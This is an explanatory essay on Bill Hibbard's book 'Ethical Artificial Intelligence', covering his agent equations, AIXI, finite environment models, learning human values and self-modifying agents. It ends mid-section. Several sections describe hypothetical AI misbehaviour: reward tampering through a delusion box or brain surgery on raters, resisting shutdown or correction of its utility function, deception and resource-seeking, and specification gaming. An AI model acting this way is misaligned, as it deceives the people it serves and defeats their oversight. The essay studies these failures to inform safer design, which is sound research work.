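# Bill Hibbard's "Ethical Artificial Intelligence" (2014–2015) and its framework for safe AI

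## The book and the theory of agents it starts from

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by Bill Hibbard, is a free book on how to design artificial intelligence (AI) that helps people rather than harming them. It is about machines more capable than their makers, which did not exist when Hibbard posted the first version in November 2014. He writes equations for what such a machine would do, works out how a machine that followed them could go wrong, and then repairs the equations. He uses this method to develop a proposed design for an AI that learns what people value and acts on it.

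Hibbard, born in 1948, is an emeritus senior scientist at the Space Science and Engineering Center of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he also earned his degrees in mathematics and computer science. He was the principal author of Vis5D, a program scientists use to explore weather simulations in three dimensions and over time. The book's title page also names the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI safety, though Hibbard's pension paid for the research. In a March 2015 interview, *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he told Luke Muehlhauser that the book is free largely because a publisher owns the rights to his earlier book, *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002), and was charging more than $100 a copy.

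Hibbard wrote for a wide readership because he believed AI will affect everyone's future. The seven mathematical chapters open and close in plain prose, so readers can skip the notation and still follow the argument. Specialists had already seen much of the material, since the book draws on eight papers that Hibbard published between 2001 and 2014 and a short article he wrote with Muehlhauser. The table marks chapters as new if they cite none of these works.

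| Chapter | Earlier paper it reworks |
|---|---|
| 1. Future AI Will be Different from Current AI | New |
| 2. How Should We Instruct AI? | New |
| 3. How Can AI Agents Learn Environment Models? | *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009) |
| 4. AI in Our Finite Universe | *Model-based utility functions* (2012); *Avoiding unintended AI behaviors* (2012); *Self-modeling agents evolving in our finite universe* (2014) |
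| 5. Unintended Instrumental Actions | New |
| 6. Self-Delusion | *Model-based utility functions* (2012) |
| 7. Learning Human Values | *Super-intelligent machines* (2001); *Avoiding unintended AI behaviors* (2012) |
| 8. Evolving and Embedded AI | *Adversarial sequence prediction* (2008); *Model-based utility functions* (2012); *Self-modeling agents evolving in our finite universe* (2014). New: the option of acting at random |
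| 9. Testing AI | *Decision support for safe AI design* (2012), matched by subject |
| 10. The Political Dimension of AI | *The technology of mind and a new social contract* (2008) |
| 11. The Quest for Meaning | New, apart from a point taken from *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014, with Muehlhauser) |

When Muehlhauser asked which parts computer scientists might find novel, Hibbard's answers included the finite models of chapter 4 and the self-modelling agents of chapter 8. Both depend on the general theory of agents in chapters 2 and 3.

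### The equations of an agent

Hibbard starts from equations because he expected machines to begin learning their own models of the world. Engineers mostly designed the model of roads, kerbs and cyclists in Google's self-driving car of 2014, so they could also specify what the car should do when a cyclist comes up on the right at a turn. A much more capable system will have to learn its model, and no person will be able to follow that model in detail, so nobody can add a safeguard for each situation. Designers can still fix the general rule by which the system chooses its actions, and they can state that rule exactly in mathematics.

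The framework is standard in AI research. An agent exchanges signals with an environment, which is everything it interacts with. Here the agent is the AI system, though the term also covers animals and even plants. At each time step t, the agent sends an action a from a finite set A and receives an observation o from a finite set O. The interaction history h up to step t is the sequence (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ).

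The agent also needs an environment model, ρ, which gives every history a probability. Write ha for the history h followed by the action a, and hao for the same thing followed by the observation o. The chance of seeing o next is then

ρ(o|ha) = ρ(hao) / Σ over o′ of ρ(hao′)

In Hibbard's example, a is driving down a street and o is seeing Bud's Diner on the right. The formula gives the probability that the agent will see the diner if it drives down that street, given everything that has happened before.

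Next comes the utility function u, a rule that gives each history a number between 0 and 1, higher for the outcomes the agent is to prefer. The last ingredient is a discount γ, also between 0 and 1, which makes later utility count for less, much as a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today. Two equations put the pieces together:

v(h) = u(h) + γ max over a of v(ha)

v(ha) = Σ over o of ρ(o|ha) v(hao)

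The first equation defines the value of a history as its current utility plus the discounted value of the best available next action. The second defines the value of an action as the average value of the histories that may follow it, weighted by probability. Each v(hao) in the second equation is the value of a slightly longer history, so computing it means applying the first equation again, and so on into the future. The total stays finite because u never exceeds 1 and future values are discounted. With γ = 0.9, no history can have a value above 10. The agent takes the action a with the highest v(ha).

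Hibbard compares this to chess, with the environment as the other player. The comparison captures how quickly possible futures branch. An agent with two possible actions and two possible observations faces more than a million histories ten steps ahead. The comparison describes the environment less well, because a chess opponent picks the reply that is worst for the player, while the equations average over the environment's possible replies.

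### Numbers instead of rules

In Hibbard's worked example, a robot police officer watches a hitman aim a gun at a victim. Each of the two people may end up dead, wounded or unharmed, which makes nine outcomes. The value of an outcome is the sum of two numbers, one for each person. The victim contributes 0.8 if unharmed, 0.4 if wounded and 0 if dead, while the hitman contributes 0.2, 0.1 or 0. The best outcome, in which nobody is shot, is therefore worth 1.

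If the robot shoots, it expects to kill the hitman and save the victim with probability 0.7 (value 0.8), and to wound the hitman and save the victim with probability 0.18 (value 0.9). These outcomes contribute 0.56 and 0.162 to the expected value. The remaining 12 per cent of cases, in which the robot misses or the victim is hurt anyway, add 0.042, for a total of 0.764. If the robot doesn't shoot, the hitman is unharmed, and the victim dies with probability 0.7 (value 0.2), is wounded with probability 0.2 (value 0.6) or escapes with probability 0.1 (value 1.0). The expected value of not shooting is only 0.36, so the robot shoots.

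The ethical judgment in this example lies entirely in the values somebody had to choose, since the arithmetic is the same whatever they are. If we keep Hibbard's probabilities but count the two lives equally, at 0.5 each, shooting is worth about 0.55 and holding fire 0.60, so the robot stands by while the hitman fires. Shooting scores higher only when the victim's share of the total is above roughly 0.53.

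Hibbard contrasts utility functions with rules like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 short story. The first law says a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The second says it must obey orders unless that breaks the first law, and the third says it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the first two. A robot facing a hitman must either injure him or let his victim come to harm, so it breaks the first law whatever it does. Asimov's fiction includes other problems, such as a criminal who divides a murder into tasks for several robots so that none of them can see the crime, or a robot with the wrong idea of who is human. Hibbard answers that a utility function ranks every outcome against every other, so it always yields a decision. It can also incorporate rules by giving each history a value based on how many rules the agent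 breaks in it and how serious they are.

This does deal with conflicts between rules. It doesn't help the robot that misidentifies humans, because that robot will build its mistake into the probabilities and be confidently wrong. It also doesn't help the robot that sees only its own part of a divided crime. Ambiguity can also return if designers define utility by a written specification, because somebody still has to say what counts as "wounded". As an example of ambiguity, Hibbard gave Muehlhauser a case then before the US Supreme Court over the words "established by the state" in the 363,086-word Affordable Care Act. Hibbard eventually proposes to avoid such ambiguity by having the machine learn human values statistically instead of reading them from a text.

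Hibbard also answers some older objections to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. To the complaint that it puts a price on human life, he replies that the values attach to whole histories and may depend on life and health alone, so no comparison with money is needed. This reply works only if money doesn't affect the values at all, because any ranking of histories that depends on both lives and wealth implies a rate of exchange between them. His reply to the objection that some things are impossible to compare is stronger. He argues that powerful AI systems will act in any case, and that some non-human process will settle whatever people decline to rank.

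### What the utility theorem proves

Behind the preference for numbers stands a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and it puts four conditions on an agent's preferences among them:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as K, and M at least as good as L, then M is at least as good as K.
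- Continuity: if L ranks between K and M, some mixture of K and M is exactly as good as L.
- Independence: if M is better than L, it stays better when the agent mixes both, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Hibbard argues that an AI agent needs only completeness and transitivity. The agent may be unable to decide between two actions if completeness fails, or may have circular preferences (L over K, M over L and K over M) if transitivity fails. He says violations of independence cannot block a choice in the same way, because the outcomes here are whole histories. Different next actions always lead to different histories, so the lotteries attached to two different actions share no outcomes. He concludes that studying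 utility maximisers can still, as he put it to Muehlhauser, "cover all cases in which the AI agent can decide among outcomes".

At a workshop on AI and ethics in January 2015, some people took "utility function" to mean a weighted sum of a few features, which would be too crude for ethics. Hibbard was right to clear up this confusion, since the theorem allows utility functions of any complexity.

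But when outcomes are whole histories, calling an agent a utility maximiser rules out almost no behaviour. For example, a robot that only turns left maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which it has turned left at each step so far, and 0 to every other history. A single right turn would reduce its utility to zero from then on. Any deterministic agent can be described as a utility maximiser in the same way, by assigning 1 to histories in which it has always done what it would do in each situation, and 0 to all others.

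The claim that incomplete preferences leave an agent unable to decide is also too strong, because such an agent could take the first acceptable option on a list. One could then describe its behaviour with a made-up utility function, as in the left-turning example, but that would make Hibbard's claim to generality true only in a trivial sense.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that if people have a complete and consistent ranking of possible futures, numbers can express it. It doesn't establish whether they have such a ranking or how a machine could discover it, and it allows both the victim's 0.8 and the equal 0.5 as utility functions. Hibbard makes much the same point when he turns to human values: "we are free to assign values to histories in any manner we like." The framework yields predictions only when utility takes a particular form, and most research had used reward.

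### AIXI and its reward signal

In a 2005 book, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal reward-maximising agent, which he called AIXI, or universal AI. AIXI's utility is a reward that it receives from the environment as part of each observation. Its environment model extends Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work on predicting sequences. AIXI treats the world as an unknown computer program and considers every program that fits the evidence.

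The definition of ρ(h) uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. It considers every program q that, given the actions in the history h, outputs exactly the observations in h. Each of these programs gets the weight 2^-|q|, where |q| is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. ρ(h) is the sum of the weights. Hibbard follows Hutter in tracing this approach to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the observations, and to Occam's razor, which favours the simplest.

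No computer can run AIXI. To find all the programs of a given length that reproduce the observations, it would have to run every program of that length, and some would never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will stop, so the search can never safely end. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent can earn more reward in one environment without earning less in another. But an agent that starts out knowing something about Earth can still easily do better on Earth, and Hibbard remarks that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI.

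In 2006, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Hibbard showed in 2009 that, for any single environment, one can choose a reference machine that brings every agent's score arbitrarily close to half its reward in that environment alone. An agent that is good at only one task can therefore come very close to the top score with a suitable reference machine.

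Hibbard's main objection is to the reward. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, the reward is part of the problem the designer has to solve. In a video game, for example, the game determines the score. In ethical AI, the utility function has to be part of the solution, because it is the designers' only means of telling the agent what they want. With a reward signal, whatever sends the signal determines what the agent is rewarded for. A person could reward good conduct by pressing a button, but the agent's goal would still be the signal, and tampering with its own observations or pressuring the person might be easier ways to increase it than good conduct. Hibbard therefore keeps Hutter's way of learning a model and drops the reward.

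### A finite substitute

He also replaces Turing machine programs with finite stochastic loop programs. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2002 that the observable universe can hold at most about 10^120 bits of information, and Hibbard reasons that a model of the universe never needs unlimited memory. Finite stochastic loop programs are ordinary programs in which arrays have a fixed size, functions cannot call themselves, and the number of times each loop runs is set before it starts. They can make random choices using a source of truly random numbers. Their memory use has a known maximum, and their computations always end.

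Such a program is equivalent to a Markov decision process, a table of states with the probabilities of moving from one to another. The table is awkward to learn, however, because n bits of memory require 2ⁿ states, which is over a billion for 30 bits. A program can encode a regularity once and use it everywhere. Hibbard therefore sees the search for short programs as an agent's version of looking for scientific laws.

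Where AIXI averages over all programs that fit, Hibbard's agent picks one. Let P(h|q) be the probability that program q produces the observations in h when it receives the actions in h. By Bayes' theorem the probability of q given h is proportional to P(h|q) × 2^-|q|, and the agent takes as its model the program that makes this largest:

λ(h) = argmax over q of P(h|q) 2^-|q|

Suppose the history is (a, 1, a, 0, b, 1), where a and b are actions and the digits are observations. Let q behave like a biased coin that ignores the actions and gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Then P(h|q) = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Hibbard also works through a program with two hidden states, which can produce the same history along two paths, with probabilities 0.024 and 0.2. These add up to 0.224, a fit 1.75 times as good as the coin's. But if this program's code is even one bit longer, its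 weight is at most half the coin's, and its better fit to only three observations doesn't make up the difference.

Unlike AIXI's model, λ(h) is computable, and the proof is short:

1. One program that certainly fits is a lookup table q₀ that just prints the observations in h in order. It produces them with probability 1, so if its length is n bits, its score is 2⁻ⁿ.
2. A program longer than n bits has a weight below 2⁻ⁿ, and P(h|q) is never more than 1, so its score is below 2⁻ⁿ as well.
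3. The winner must therefore have at most n bits. There are finitely many such programs, and the agent can check them all.

The same limit on program length would not make AIXI computable, since some programs within the limit might never halt. Hibbard's search is computable but far from practical. It takes exponential time, because the lookup table grows with the history and each added bit doubles the number of candidates. Hibbard presents the computability result as a convenience for theory and says that an agent inside a finite universe will have to approximate.

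Choosing a single program also means that when two explanations are nearly tied, the agent acts as if the slightly better one were certain. If that program is deterministic, the agent gives zero probability to every outcome the program doesn't predict, until events prove it wrong. This seems a drawback in a system whose designers worry about rare disasters. Hibbard acknowledges that the choice departs from Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation consistent with the observations, and he gives an alternative that sums over all finite programs. An agent can approximate that sum to any desired accuracy but can't compute it exactly in finite time.

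Even if a finite program generates the observations, λ(h) is not guaranteed to find that program in the end. The true program may by bad luck produce a misleading history, and a shorter program with identical behaviour will always outscore it. Hibbard shows that, averaged over all sequences of actions, the chance that a given rival outscores the true program is at most 2 to the power of the true program's length minus the rival's. A rival 20 bits longer therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. Among programs that eventually settle into one recurring set of states, the model's behaviour also becomes very similar to the true program's as the history grows.

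That second result averages over all sequences of actions as if they were equally likely, as though the agent acted at random, but an agent with a purpose visits some parts of its world and avoids others. The result also doesn't cover worlds that can settle permanently into one of several different conditions. Hibbard adds that the universe has far more possible states than there are moments in a trillion years, even if each moment is the shortest interval recognised in physics, so he calls any such convergence "purely theoretical" for the real world.

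## From rewarding happiness to learning human values, 2001–2012

Before he wrote about utility functions, Hibbard thought machines should take their values from human happiness. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected laws like Asimov's as hopelessly ambiguous and proposed giving machines the emotion of love for all humans instead. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build these recognisers permanently into a more powerful learning machine as the source of its rewards. The machine would learn to do more of whatever made people happier.

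Hibbard already saw that a machine maximising average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, because their deaths would raise the average. He wanted the machine to act more like a loving mother, who values each child and gives the most care where it is most needed.

### The dispute over smiles

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), argued against the proposal for years on public mailing lists. In *Re: FAI and SSSM*, Yudkowsky (2002) predicted that a machine able to modify itself would delete the parts that adjust its goals, since changing its goals would make it do less to achieve its current ones. He also asked what would become of people who want something other than happiness.

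In his best-known objection, from May 2003, he argued that an AI rewarded for signs of happiness could drug people, or replace them with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" that display the same signs. Early on, the AI could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so the design would seem to work. It would fail once the AI could produce smiles more easily in other ways.

In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) replied that any truly intelligent machine has a model of the world that will connect happiness with family life, food, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with drug addiction. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but that it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording. But Hibbard presumably cared about his wife as well as the sound. A machine rewarded for the sound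 alone would have no reason to object to a tape recording, and a better model of the world would only help it find such a recording.

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter in which he asked whether Hibbard's AI would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) answered in *Re: Two draft papers* that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by such pictures. Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky in *Reply to AIRisk* of imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

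Yudkowsky replied that the outcome looks stupid only to somebody who already knows what the programmers wanted. Any competent system can tell two pictures apart, but whether it counts both as smiles depends on the rule it has learned, and many rules fit the same training examples. He often illustrated this with a possibly untrue story about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. In the story, all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise clouds instead.

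His later post *Magical Categories* quantifies the problem. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Training examples rule out only some of these classifications, and how the machine generalises determines which of the remaining ones it learns.

Hibbard replied that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people about what counts as human will learn that a smiley doesn't. In 2004 he had replaced the fixed recognisers with ones that keep learning, reinforced by people's agreement, and in his email of 15 June 2006 he repudiated the fixed version. His argument seems right as long as real people are doing the agreeing. But as Yudkowsky pointed out, a powerful machine could manufacture the signal of agreement. Yudkowsky also argued that even a perfect detector of human smiles wouldn't help, because the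 machine could wire real faces into permanent smiles.

Hibbard eventually accepted something close to this last point. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he acknowledged that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the general problem to Hutter and another researcher, Daniel Dewey, and still considered the smiley-face claim mistaken, though now moot. The book repeats the admission, with a drawing of an AI performing brain surgery on the person who rewards it. Such an AI corrupts the reward generator, meaning that it raises the measured value by changing the people who supply it.

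### The delusion box

A machine can also leave people alone and tamper with its own observations instead. Ring and Orseau studied this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) using an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the agent and the rest of the environment. Each of the agent's actions consists of an ordinary action and a short program for the box. The program can change any observation before it reaches the agent. Ring and Orseau considered four agents, all built on AIXI.

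| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each observation | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations at once |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations easy to predict |
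| Knowledge-seeking | Observations it could not predict | Not consistently, since its own program can teach it little |

A reinforcement-learning agent will use the box if it is sure enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects without the box, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward in a world that has no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. When r is 0.5, this threshold is about two-thirds. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration has already made the agent sure enough, and they present their results as "statements" with "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs.

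The reinforcement-learning agent could still be dangerous after deluding itself, because it only has to overwrite its reward and can go on observing the world. In a simplified case where the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, Ring and Orseau argue that the best such agent acts exactly like one whose sole aim is to preserve its code. It would then have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

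The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the delusion box, but Hibbard did not think it solved the problem, because an agent built only to learn has no reason to consider how its methods affect others. He wanted a solution that would work with utility functions people might actually choose.

### Valuing the world instead of the signal

His remedy came from thinking about his dogs. He couldn't see or hear them as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, reasonably happy. What mattered to him was the dogs' condition as he understood it, and deceiving his own senses would only have made him worse at looking after them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) turns this into a definition:

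u(h) = Σ over z of P(z|h,q) u(h,z)

Here q is the environment model the agent has learned, and z is one way the hidden states of that model could have unfolded, given the interaction history h. The agent assigns a utility to each z and averages these utilities, weighted by probability. Suppose utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. If the model gives a 90 per cent chance that he is healthy, the average is 0.9. If the agent programmed a delusion box to show a healthy John Smith, the picture would be no evidence about his health, because the agent's model includes the box.

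The book's second example shows what the agent loses by leaving the box on. The world contains a hidden bit that keeps its value for four steps, and then a coin toss resets it. The agent scores 1 whenever its guess from the previous step matches the bit. An agent that keeps watching can be certain on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent with the box permanently on can only guess, so it averages 0.5.

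The score of 0.875 assumes that the agent sees the current bit before it guesses the next one. In the book, the agent usually acts before it observes, so each guess is based on a value two steps old and the average drops to 0.75, which is still better than permanent self-delusion. But the agent needs to look only once every four steps, straight after the coin toss, and could leave the box on for the other three without lowering its score. The example shows that permanent self-delusion is a bad strategy, which is a weaker claim than Hibbard's conclusion that the agent will not delude itself. His other example supports that conclusion better, because the pattern has a one-in-a-hundred chance of breaking at every step, so even a moment of delusion makes the agent's estimates slightly worse.

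Both examples work only if the world stays partly unpredictable. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the true model would gain nothing from further observation. Hibbard thinks real agents will never face such a world, because physics is fundamentally random.

The designers' description also has to match something in the learned model. They write "John Smith" and "healthy" before they know what the model will look like, and it might contain no match, or several. Hibbard expects designers to handle this by making reasonable assumptions about the world. The model must also be accurate. Hibbard notes that an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while drying its hair.

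Later theorists treated self-delusion as one case of a wider problem, in which the reward an agent observes differs from the reward its designers intended. In one boat-racing game, an agent gets a high score by going in circles and never finishes the race, though it isn't deluded about anything. A model-based utility function defined by the score would rank circling just as highly, so Hibbard's remedy works only if the designers have described the right goal. An agent might also change how it represents the world until some easier outcome counts as success. Hibbard's definition guards against this in principle, because the agent can't choose its model, which is whichever one best explains its history.

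### One agent to watch and another to act

Human values are the right thing to describe for an ethical AI, but this creates a circular problem. Learning human values takes a powerful AI, but a powerful AI is safe only if it already has those values. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard avoids this problem by dividing the work between two agents.

The modelling agent observes people and learns an environment model, but takes no actions. To learn how the world responds to actions, it needs a history that includes some, so many surrogate agents act in its place. Each surrogate talks with one person and has no contact with the other surrogates, so none can build up a picture of society as a whole, which Hibbard thinks would make a system dangerous. At a time the designers choose, the modelling agent outputs the model that best explains everything it has observed.

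Hibbard argues that this report will be honest. The history is complete before the agent computes its model, so the report can't change it, and the agent makes no predictions about what people will do with the report. This argument is convincing for a program that only searches for the best model. It applies less well to the surrogates, which have to hold natural conversations with people before anyone has solved the problem of values. Keeping the surrogates apart limits the damage they can do to society, but not the damage each one can do to the person it talks to.

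The acting agent then uses the model to choose actions. It presents a possible future to a simulated person in the model, who replies with a number between 0 and 1, so the agent doesn't need to understand how the simulated people work. Because the model is partly random, the agent averages over the replies the person might give. Parents or guardians answer for small children.

### Why today's people do the judging

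In the simplest version, the agent asks each simulated person how they like their future. The brain surgery problem returns, because the agent can raise the ratings by altering the people who give them. Hibbard corrects this by having people as they are now rate the futures. Here is an invented example with one person, who has chronic pain.

| What the agent does | Her rating once she is living in that future | Her rating of it today |
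|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cures the pain | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Alters her brain so that everything pleases her | 1.00 | 0.05 |

An agent that maximises the middle column operates on her brain, while one that maximises the right-hand column cures the pain. The second agent's later actions can't change what she thinks today, so it gains nothing by making her easier to please. It can still change people in ways they now welcome, such as curing their depression.

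Hibbard writes this as a three-argument utility function, u(hₘ, hₓ, h′). Here hₘ is the history used to learn the model, hₓ specifies the moment whose people do the judging, and h′ is the future they judge. In this design, hₓ is the same as hₘ, the present. Hibbard separates them in later chapters because he also wants the values to change as humanity changes.

To let a simulated person of today rate a future she doesn't live in, the agent runs the model at two moments and connects them, so that she can explore a short stretch of that future through pictures and sound. The agent also supplies the software that produces the pictures. A brief visit to a world of altered, constantly smiling people might leave a rather good impression, and the 0.05 in the example depends on her finding out what happened to her. Hibbard concedes that looking at a future is less accurate than living in it, but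 expects that people will generally recognise a catastrophe when they see one.

### Combining the ratings

The agent still has to combine billions of ratings into one number. Hibbard admits that adding up different people's utilities has no rigorous basis, but the alternative he sees is an AI that serves one person, who would in effect be a dictator. He limits each person's ratings to between 0 and 1, his version of one person, one vote. But someone who rates every future either 0 or 1 has more influence than someone whose ratings stay between 0.4 and 0.6, so people who feel strongly, or exaggerate, count for more.

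Maximising a plain average can leave some people badly off as long as others do well. Hibbard therefore considers having the agent maximise the lowest rating, a rule drawn from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities should benefit the worst-off most. Hibbard settles on a compromise in which the agent passes each rating through a concave function, which rises ever more slowly, and averages the results. Raising a low rating then gains more than raising a high one by the same amount. In the next invented example, three people rate three futures, and the concave function is f(x) = (3x − x²)/2.

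| Future | Ratings | Average | Lowest | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00, 0.80, 0.10 | **0.63** | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | **0.72** |
| C | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | **0.55** | 0.67 |

Each rule would lead the agent to choose a different future. Hibbard doubts that any society would accept an AI that worked only for its least contented members, and the lowest-rating rule has technical faults too. One inconsolable person could keep the minimum low whatever the agent did. Deaths cause a worse problem. If a dead person counts as 0, the minimum stays at 0 permanently, but if the dead are left out, the agent can raise the minimum by letting the unhappiest person die. The compromise counts the dead as 0 and keeps them in the average, which also deals with the danger Hibbard saw in 2001.

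None of these formulas includes Rawls's other principle, that everyone has an equal right to basic liberties. An AI using the compromise would protect a minority's freedom only as far as the ratings happened to support doing so. Somebody also has to decide how sharply the function bends, which affects how much the AI favours people with low ratings.

### Actions, not drives

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any advanced AI will protect itself, keep its goals from changing and gather resources, because these things help with nearly every goal. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives". Hibbard had seen something similar in 1980 in a program he wrote to play the board game Othello. The program improved greatly once it took into account the number of moves it had available minus the number its opponent had. Soon nobody in his department could beat it, and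 its opponents often had only one or two legal moves. He expects a powerful AI to narrow people's options in the same way if that raises its utility, and also to spy, mislead, and perhaps make people fall in love with it.

Hibbard rejects the word "drives" because a utility-maximising agent has no motive besides its utility function. It deceives people only when deception raises expected utility. He calls such behaviour "unintended instrumental actions". If people prefer futures without deception, some utility function expresses that preference, and an agent with that function will avoid deceiving them.

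This is correct, but it doesn't make the behaviour less likely under a slightly wrong function. Omohundro argued that resources and survival help with almost any goal, so whatever makes an agent refrain from seeking them has to outweigh a real advantage. Hibbard's raters can also object only to what they notice. If the agent reaches a pleasant future through a lie that nobody discovers, people exploring that future may rate it highly.

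The outcome therefore depends on how accurately the agent learns what people value. Muehlhauser and Helm, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), argue from psychology that human values are complex and hard to specify. They describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes handed them the one they had rejected. Many of the men then explained why they had preferred it. Hibbard concludes that people can't write their values down and that machines should learn them statistically, much as translation software improved when it learned from large samples of text instead of linguists' rules.

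However, the experiment raises a problem for his own design, because an accurate simulation of those men would give the same unreliable answers. Hibbard hopes that averaging over many people will filter out the inconsistencies. It should filter out errors that differ from person to person, but not a prejudice that most people share. He acknowledges this, noting that the Nazis came to power in one democracy and that slavery lasted for decades in another.

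In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard called doubts about machines learning human values "overly pessimistic", since people are good at learning the values of those close to them. In the book he adds that long-married couples can finish each other's sentences. But couples learn about each other in ordinary life, whereas the agent has to predict reactions to futures unlike anything in its history. Yudkowsky had earlier made the same objection, that examples don't show a machine how to judge new cases. For example, he said that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off life support is murder.

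The 2012 design handles such cases better than the 2001 proposal did. The agent would show the case to simulated people and let them think about it, instead of stretching a learned category to cover life support. If the simulations are good enough, their answers will include moral reasoning that nobody has done yet. But nobody can check an answer about a future that never happens, and Hibbard says the calculation is too large to carry out exactly, even with all the resources in the universe. A real agent would have to sample a few futures and simplify its model of each person, so its estimates of what people value would contain errors of unknown size.

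## Agents that grow and change, and how to test them, 2008–2014

An agent that can only approximate the best action would do better with a bigger computer, so it has a reason to change itself. Hibbard wanted to know whether its values would survive the changes. His first answer, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, was that an ideal agent with unlimited computing power will not choose to modify itself. The book repeats this as Proposition 8.1.

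### Why an ideal agent leaves itself alone

At each step the agent in Proposition 8.1 chooses an action together with a policy, which is the rule it will use to choose actions from then on. It picks the pair with the highest expected value according to its current utility function. If keeping its present policy ties for best, it keeps it. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that after some history the agent switches to a new policy. Since ties go to the old policy, the new one must have a strictly higher expected value.
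2. An expected value is an average over the observations that could come next. There must therefore be at least one observation after which the new policy does strictly better than the old one.
3. After that observation, however, the old policy would itself choose the best available pair of action and policy. Nothing can do strictly better than that, so the agent never makes the switch.

The agent therefore keeps its utility function and its discount, but it updates its environment model. It can't use its present model to work out that a different one would predict better, so it has to compare models by how well they explain past observations. Hibbard makes this updating a fixed part of the design instead of something the agent chooses.

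The rule about ties matters a great deal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that plays through a text interface. A bug lets the program enter a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. Whether it enters the command depends on how it evaluates future outcomes.

| Agent | How it judges a possible future | What it does about the bug |
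|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at that time | Enters the command |
| Ignorant | By its current utility function, assuming it will go on choosing moves as it does now | Is indifferent, so it may enter the command by accident |
| Realistic | By its current utility function, foreseeing that its altered self would play badly | Leaves the command alone |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy makes only harmless changes to itself, however it breaks ties. Hibbard's proposition shows only that some optimal policy does not modify itself, which Everitt and colleagues note is also true of ignorant agents.

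Their result also has two drawbacks. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If the designers meant the utility function to change as the agent learns, the agent has a reason to stop learning. The second drawback affects Hibbard's design because he wants the agent's values to change as humanity changes.

Real agents also break the proof's other assumptions. Proposition 8.1 assumes that an agent can compute its equations exactly and that the world can affect it only through observations. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents like this "dualistic". They stand outside their environment and have to be larger than it. A real agent runs on hardware inside the world, where other agents can spy on it, damage it or alter its memory.

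### The Löbian obstacle

Some researchers hoped to keep a changing agent safe by requiring it to prove that an action would achieve its goal before taking that action. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in 2013. An agent of this kind might build a more capable successor that also acts only on proofs, but first it has to be sure that whatever the successor proves is true.

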